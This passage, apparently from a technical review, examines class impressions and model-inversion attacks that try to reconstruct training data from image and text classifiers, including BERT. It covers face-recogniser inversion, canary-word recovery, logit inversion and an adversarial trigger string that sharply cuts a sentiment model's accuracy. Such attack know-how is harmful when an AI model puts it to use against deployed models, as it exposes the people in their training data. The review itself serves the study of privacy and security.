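where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is much like training, except that training changes the weights to suit the images, while this search changes an image to suit the weights. Their network had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million photos, and each picture combined several aspects of its category. They added the average training image to each result before displaying it, so even these pictures contain a little real data.

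For a linear model with S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact answer, I = w_c / (2λ). The picture is the weights of the class, and λ changes only its contrast.

The weights, in turn, come from the training images. In softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, a training step on image x changes w_c by

- +η(1 − p_c) x if x has label c
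- −η p_c x if x has another label

where η is the step size and p_c is the model's current probability for c. If the weights start at zero, w_c ends up as a weighted sum of the class's own training images minus a weighted sum of all the others. Images that the model finds difficult count for more. The class picture of a linear model is therefore literally made of training data, but as a blend.

### A likeness from a face recogniser

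Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, showed that such a blend can reveal what a person looks like. They trained three models to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photos of each. For each name, they then started from a blank image and searched for the one to which the model assigned that name with the highest probability. This is model inversion, the use of a trained model to reconstruct information about its training data.

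They showed the results to online workers, who saw five photos and had to pick the same person or say the person was absent. With softmax regression, the workers picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was present. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

The other two models had hidden layers and classified faces more accurately, with error rates of 4.2% and 3.3% compared with 7.5% for the softmax model. But their reconstructions were fainter or blurrier. This makes sense if the softmax reconstruction is close to a blend of photos, since hidden layers remove the direct link between weights and pixels.

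The correct photo in each line-up came from outside the training set, so the experiment tested whether the picture looked like the person, not whether it reproduced a particular training photo.

### Why "positive review" has no likeness

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that inversion produces only an average of the features that characterise a class. The average of several photos of one person still looks like that person, but if a class contains many different people or objects, the average doesn't look like any of them. When they inverted a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as "airplane" and "dog", the results showed no recognisable object.

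The search output is not exactly an average of the class, because even in the linear case the search subtracts the other classes, and in a deep network it can favour extreme examples over typical ones. The CIFAR-10 result may also be partly due to a weak search, since later methods have produced recognisable objects. Neither point affects the main argument, which is that the search optimises for a label, and its objective doesn't favour training texts or images over others that fit the label equally well.

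In naive Bayes, we can prove that the training examples are unrecoverable. Suppose one training set has two positive reviews, "moving funny" and "clever warm", and another has "moving warm" and "clever funny". If their negative reviews are the same, both sets give the same word counts and therefore the same model, so no search could recover from the model which words occurred together.

Neural networks can store more than word counts. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which systematises ten reconstruction attacks on image models, describes a theorem by Haim and colleagues about certain two-class networks under an idealised form of training. The theorem expresses the final weights as a combination of the network's derivatives at the training examples. In a linear model, those derivatives are the examples themselves, which gives the weighted sum above. Under these assumptions, an attacker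 can recover individual training images by searching for a set of examples that would produce the weights, rather than for an input that maximises a class score.

### Impressions in place of data

Mopuri and colleagues used class impressions to develop universal perturbations, faint patterns that change a classifier's prediction when added to almost any image.

They started each class impression from random noise and adjusted it to raise the logit of the chosen class. They repeatedly rotated the image by up to five degrees, rescaled and cropped it, shifted its colours and added noise, so that the result would not depend on exact pixel positions. They stopped when the model's confidence reached a level drawn at random between 0.55 and 0.99, to get a mix of easy and hard examples. Most of these impressions are therefore less extreme than text impressions, whose search continues until the loss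 stops falling.

They made 10 impressions for each of 1,000 classes and used them to train a network that generates perturbations. The table shows how often the perturbations changed a prediction, averaged over six classifiers.

| Perturbation | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.3% |
| Earlier method without data | 56.6% |
| Method using class impressions | 76.4% |
| Earlier method using real images | 84.7% |

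The impressions worked almost as well as real images on one of the smaller networks (92.4% compared with 93.8%), but much worse than real images on ResNet-152, the deepest one (60.7% compared with 84.0%). The method that used real images also computed its perturbations differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Training the same generator on ten real photos per class would isolate that effect.

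*Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) returns to the original purpose of class impressions, which is to show what a network has learned. It adjusts each pixel's step size by the pixel's importance to the class.

Researchers have thus used nearly the same optimisation for three purposes, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Purpose | Evidence that it works |
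|---|---|
| Showing what a model associates with a class | Changing the feature in real inputs changes the predictions |
| Standing in for missing data | A system developed on synthetic inputs does nearly as well as one developed on real data |
| Recovering training examples | The results resemble the training examples more than they resemble similar examples the model never saw |

An impression can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Mopuri and colleagues say they don't aim for natural-looking images, because their attack only needs images that the classifier labels confidently.

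### What a prior adds

Recovering something that looks like a photo usually requires a prior. The simplest priors penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, since most natural images are fairly smooth.

*Dreaming to Distill* (2019) introduced DeepInversion, which uses information stored in the network itself. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance of their inputs during training. As Wen and colleagues explain, DeepInversion penalises synthetic images whose statistics differ from the stored ones. In outline, it minimises

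−log p_c(x) + smoothness penalty + Σ_l (‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖v_l(x) − s_l‖)

where μ_l(x) and v_l(x) are the mean and variance that the synthetic images produce in layer l, and m_l and s_l are the stored values.

The stored values are traces of the training data, but they pool all the classes. If a synthetic picture of a dog has realistic grass, the grass may reflect what is common in the whole dataset and be only weak evidence of what the network associates with dogs. This prior is also unavailable for BERT, because BERT uses layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for every input and stores no averages.

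*The Secret Revealer* used a generator trained on other images of faces, much as Barbalau and colleagues did for film reviews. The search minimises −log p_c(G(z)) over the generator's codes z. Every result looks like a face because the generator can produce little else.

Suppose the classifier recognises a man by his eyebrows and doesn't use his ears. The generator still has to draw ears, so it draws plausible ones based on the faces it was trained on. They will be as sharp as the eyebrows, and a viewer can't tell which came from the classifier. A crude impression at least doesn't add plausible details from elsewhere.

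### Image inversion in 2025 and 2026

Current attacks on face recognisers still depend on such a generator. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the usual generator was trained on a collection of faces that includes none of the people in the two standard test datasets. If the result resembles a particular person in those datasets, the likeness must have come from the classifier, though the generator may have supplied many of the details. The differences between the two sets of faces also make the private images harder to reconstruct, and one recent attack adjusts the generator during the search to reduce those differences.

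Researchers normally use a separate face classifier to check whether an attack has worked. The classifiers used for this in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) correctly identified 96.5% and 94.9% of real test photos from the two datasets.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tests face recognisers with and without defences against inversion. It compares the standard attack with two versions that have a different loss and larger steps. The table shows how often the judge recognised the right person in reconstructions from one type of network.

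| Target model | Standard attack | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID defence | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS defence | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The defences had mostly made the search harder without removing the information from the model. A class impression can likewise fail to show an association the model has learned.

The choice of judge also affects the results. For one model trained to resist small adversarial changes, the usual judge recognised 43.0% of the faces, while a judge with similar training recognised 90.1% of them. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct, and take the disagreement as a sign of how much the reported leakage depends on the judge.

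Models that were more robust to adversarial changes also generally leaked more recognisable faces. This may be because robust models rely more on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face, and less on subtle pixel patterns. Robust text classifiers might likewise have more readable impressions, but this evidence covers only faces.

The success rate of 96.9% measures only how often a judge recognised the person. Each class is one individual, as in the experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues, so these results don't contradict the objection of Shokri and colleagues.

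### Synthetic text that nobody can read

For text, the clearest example of synthetic inputs replacing training data is data-free distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one without the original training set. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT classifiers in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*. They optimised embeddings until the large model assigned them a randomly chosen label, without ever converting them into words. They then trained the small model to copy the large model's responses to these embeddings.

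| Training input for the four-layer model | AG News (4 topics) | DBPedia (14 topics) | IMDb (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 93.8% | 99.3% | 85.9% |
| Synthetic embeddings | 88.2% | 94.1% | 77.2% |
| Random words | 78.5% | 77.3% | 67.6% |

The synthetic embeddings did clearly better than random words, though Ma and colleagues call them "incomprehensible". Inputs can therefore carry useful information about a classifier even when people can't understand them.

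Random words also worked surprisingly well, probably because the small model started with the large model's embedding table and some of its layers. These already contained much of what the large model had learned, so training required only some inputs on which to compare the two models' outputs.

Ma and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on AG News. Random vectors gave 25.1% accuracy, which is chance for four topics, and optimising them for a label raised this to 44.2%. Putting BERT's usual start and end markers around the optimised vectors then gave the largest gain, raising accuracy to 80.3%. Matching BERT's usual input format seems to have mattered more than making the input typical of a topic. But they don't report accuracy for random vectors with the markers, so it is uncertain how much the optimisation contributed.

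### Text Revealer and its baseline

Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, tried to recover actual training text from BERT classifiers. They randomly split a set of short emotional messages and a set of Yelp reviews, using 20% of each to train a classifier and giving the attacker the other 80% as public data. The attacker trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the public data and used the classifier's loss to steer GPT-2's output towards each label.

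Their main measure is the share of words in the private texts that the attack recovered, excluding very common words. They also ran GPT-2 without guidance from the classifier, and a search on embeddings without a language model. The embedding search is close to a class impression.

| Method | Emotion messages | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search alone | 34.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-2 alone | 59.4% | 73.2% |
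| GPT-2 guided by the classifier | 67.8% | 84.3% |

Most of the words can be recovered without access to the classifier. GPT-2 found 73.2% of the Yelp vocabulary by writing ordinary reviews, and guidance from the classifier added 11 percentage points. The embedding search did slightly better than GPT-2 on Yelp, although its output was meaningless. This suggests that the measure mostly rewards a wide vocabulary, and a long enough list of random words might also score well.

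The printed examples look more impressive. For the private message "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", the attack produced "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". Another output and a private review both mention a restaurant called The Parlor in Phoenix.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose the private text for each example by looking for the longest match. Among thousands of short messages, some will resemble almost any sentence about feeling blessed. The restaurant's name could have come from the public reviews, since they belong to the same dataset as the private ones. One could check by searching for matches in a third set of reviews that neither model had seen. If those matches were as close, the attack would have recovered what people usually write in reviews rather than the private reviews.

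### Finding one missing word

Researchers who plant a sentence in the training data can check whether an attack recovers it correctly. In *Deconstructing Classifiers*, Elmahdy and Salem (2023) added 14 short sentences, known as canaries, to the training data of BERT classifiers. They then assumed that an attacker knows a canary's label and every word but one, and ranked the candidates for the missing word.

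One of their baselines tries each of 22,413 tokens in the gap and ranks them using only the class score, the probability of the label. A random ranking would put the right token at about rank 11,200 on average. The table gives the right token's median rank over the 14 sentences, calculated from their published results.

| Copies of each sentence | Yelp (5 labels) | Reddit (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|
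| 5 | about 2,430 | about 3,250 |
| 25 | about 2,030 | about 1,130 |
| 100 | about 2,950 | about 410 |

The class score clearly contains some information about the missing word, but even with 100 copies, hundreds or thousands of other words usually score better. There are exceptions, such as "move" in the sentence "Love makes the chest move", where the word reached an average rank of 2 with 100 copies in the Reddit data.

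More copies helped a lot on Reddit but not on Yelp. Both training sets had 10,000 texts, so an average Reddit class had 100 and an average Yelp class had 2,000. A hundred copies of one sentence would double the size of an average Reddit class but add only 5% to a Yelp class. The Reddit case resembles that of the faces, where each class was small and its members had a lot in common.

Elmahdy and Salem's own method first uses a language model to make a shortlist. In the Reddit data with 100 copies, this improves the median rank to about 120. The rank is even better, about 90, when the shortlist comes from the original public BERT, which never saw the planted sentences. As in *Text Revealer*, much of the improvement comes from general knowledge of language. Each shortlist also seems to extend just far enough to include the right word, and a real attacker wouldn't know where to end it.

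Planting several versions of one sentence in the training data, each with a different last word and a different label, made the class score work much better. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) similarly reports that planting a supporting sentence under one other label greatly improved recovery of the original.

In such data, the last word becomes a planted cue. It decides the label, so learning it reduces the classifier's training error. These attacks therefore work best on the kind of word that a class impression is meant to reveal. A private detail that doesn't help distinguish the labels is much harder to recover from the class score.

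### Recovering an input from its output

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports far more exact reconstructions. Its method, SODA, recovered natural text of up to 17 tokens from a language model's output logits. On a model with 33 million parameters, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random strings of one to ten tokens. The rate was 100% for strings of three tokens and 13.6% for strings of ten.

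In SODA, an attacker sees the numbers that a model produced for a particular text and tries to recover that text. Distinct inputs tend to produce distinct outputs, so only the original text is likely to match all the numbers. A class impression has no original text to recover, because the researcher chooses the target output, such as a high probability of "positive", and an enormous number of texts would produce it.

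A text classifier also returns much less information than the language model, which returns 50,257 logits for each output token. In a test on very short inputs, SODA recovered 99.9% of the inputs from all the logits for a single output token, but only 0.7% from the token itself. A two-label classifier returns only one independent probability. Even if we could read it to six decimal places, it would have only about a million possible values, while a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10^43 ten-word texts. On average, about 10^37 texts would share each value.

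SODA's results don't show whether the model memorized its training data either, because SODA recovered random strings of tokens, almost none of which could have been in that data.

### How much of a text impression is memory?

Mopuri and colleagues use "memory" to mean the learned parameters. In that sense, every class impression comes from the model's memory, but so does a nonsense string that exploits a quirk of the network.

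Wen and colleagues give a narrower definition, which they take from Feldman. A model's memorisation of an example is the difference between two probabilities:

P(correct label | example in the training data) − P(correct label | example left out)

If models label an odd review correctly 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 40% of the time when they haven't, its memorisation score is 0.55.

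Text classifiers do seem to memorise in this sense. In the Yelp experiment by Zhang and colleagues, BERT correctly labelled 95.1% of its own training reviews but only 64.4% of the public ones. This means the model can supply the label given the review. But generating a class impression requires going from the label to the text, and memorising the labels of thousands of reviews doesn't make any one of them the highest-scoring input.

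Nobody seems to have shown that a text impression reproduces a training sentence, and the published ones look nothing like real sentences. The best evidence of memorization is in single words, such as "sleeping" in the impressions for the contradiction class. Another possible example is "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", a trigger that Singla and colleagues built from their sentiment impressions. It reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1%. The last two words look like film directors' surnames. If those names occur mainly in favourable reviews, the search has recovered a small fact about the training data.

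"Reconstructed from the model's memory" therefore fairly describes some of the words in a text impression, if "memory" means learned associations between words and labels. It is misleading for whole sentences, because the search determines which words are combined, and finding two words in the same impression is not evidence that they appeared in the same review.
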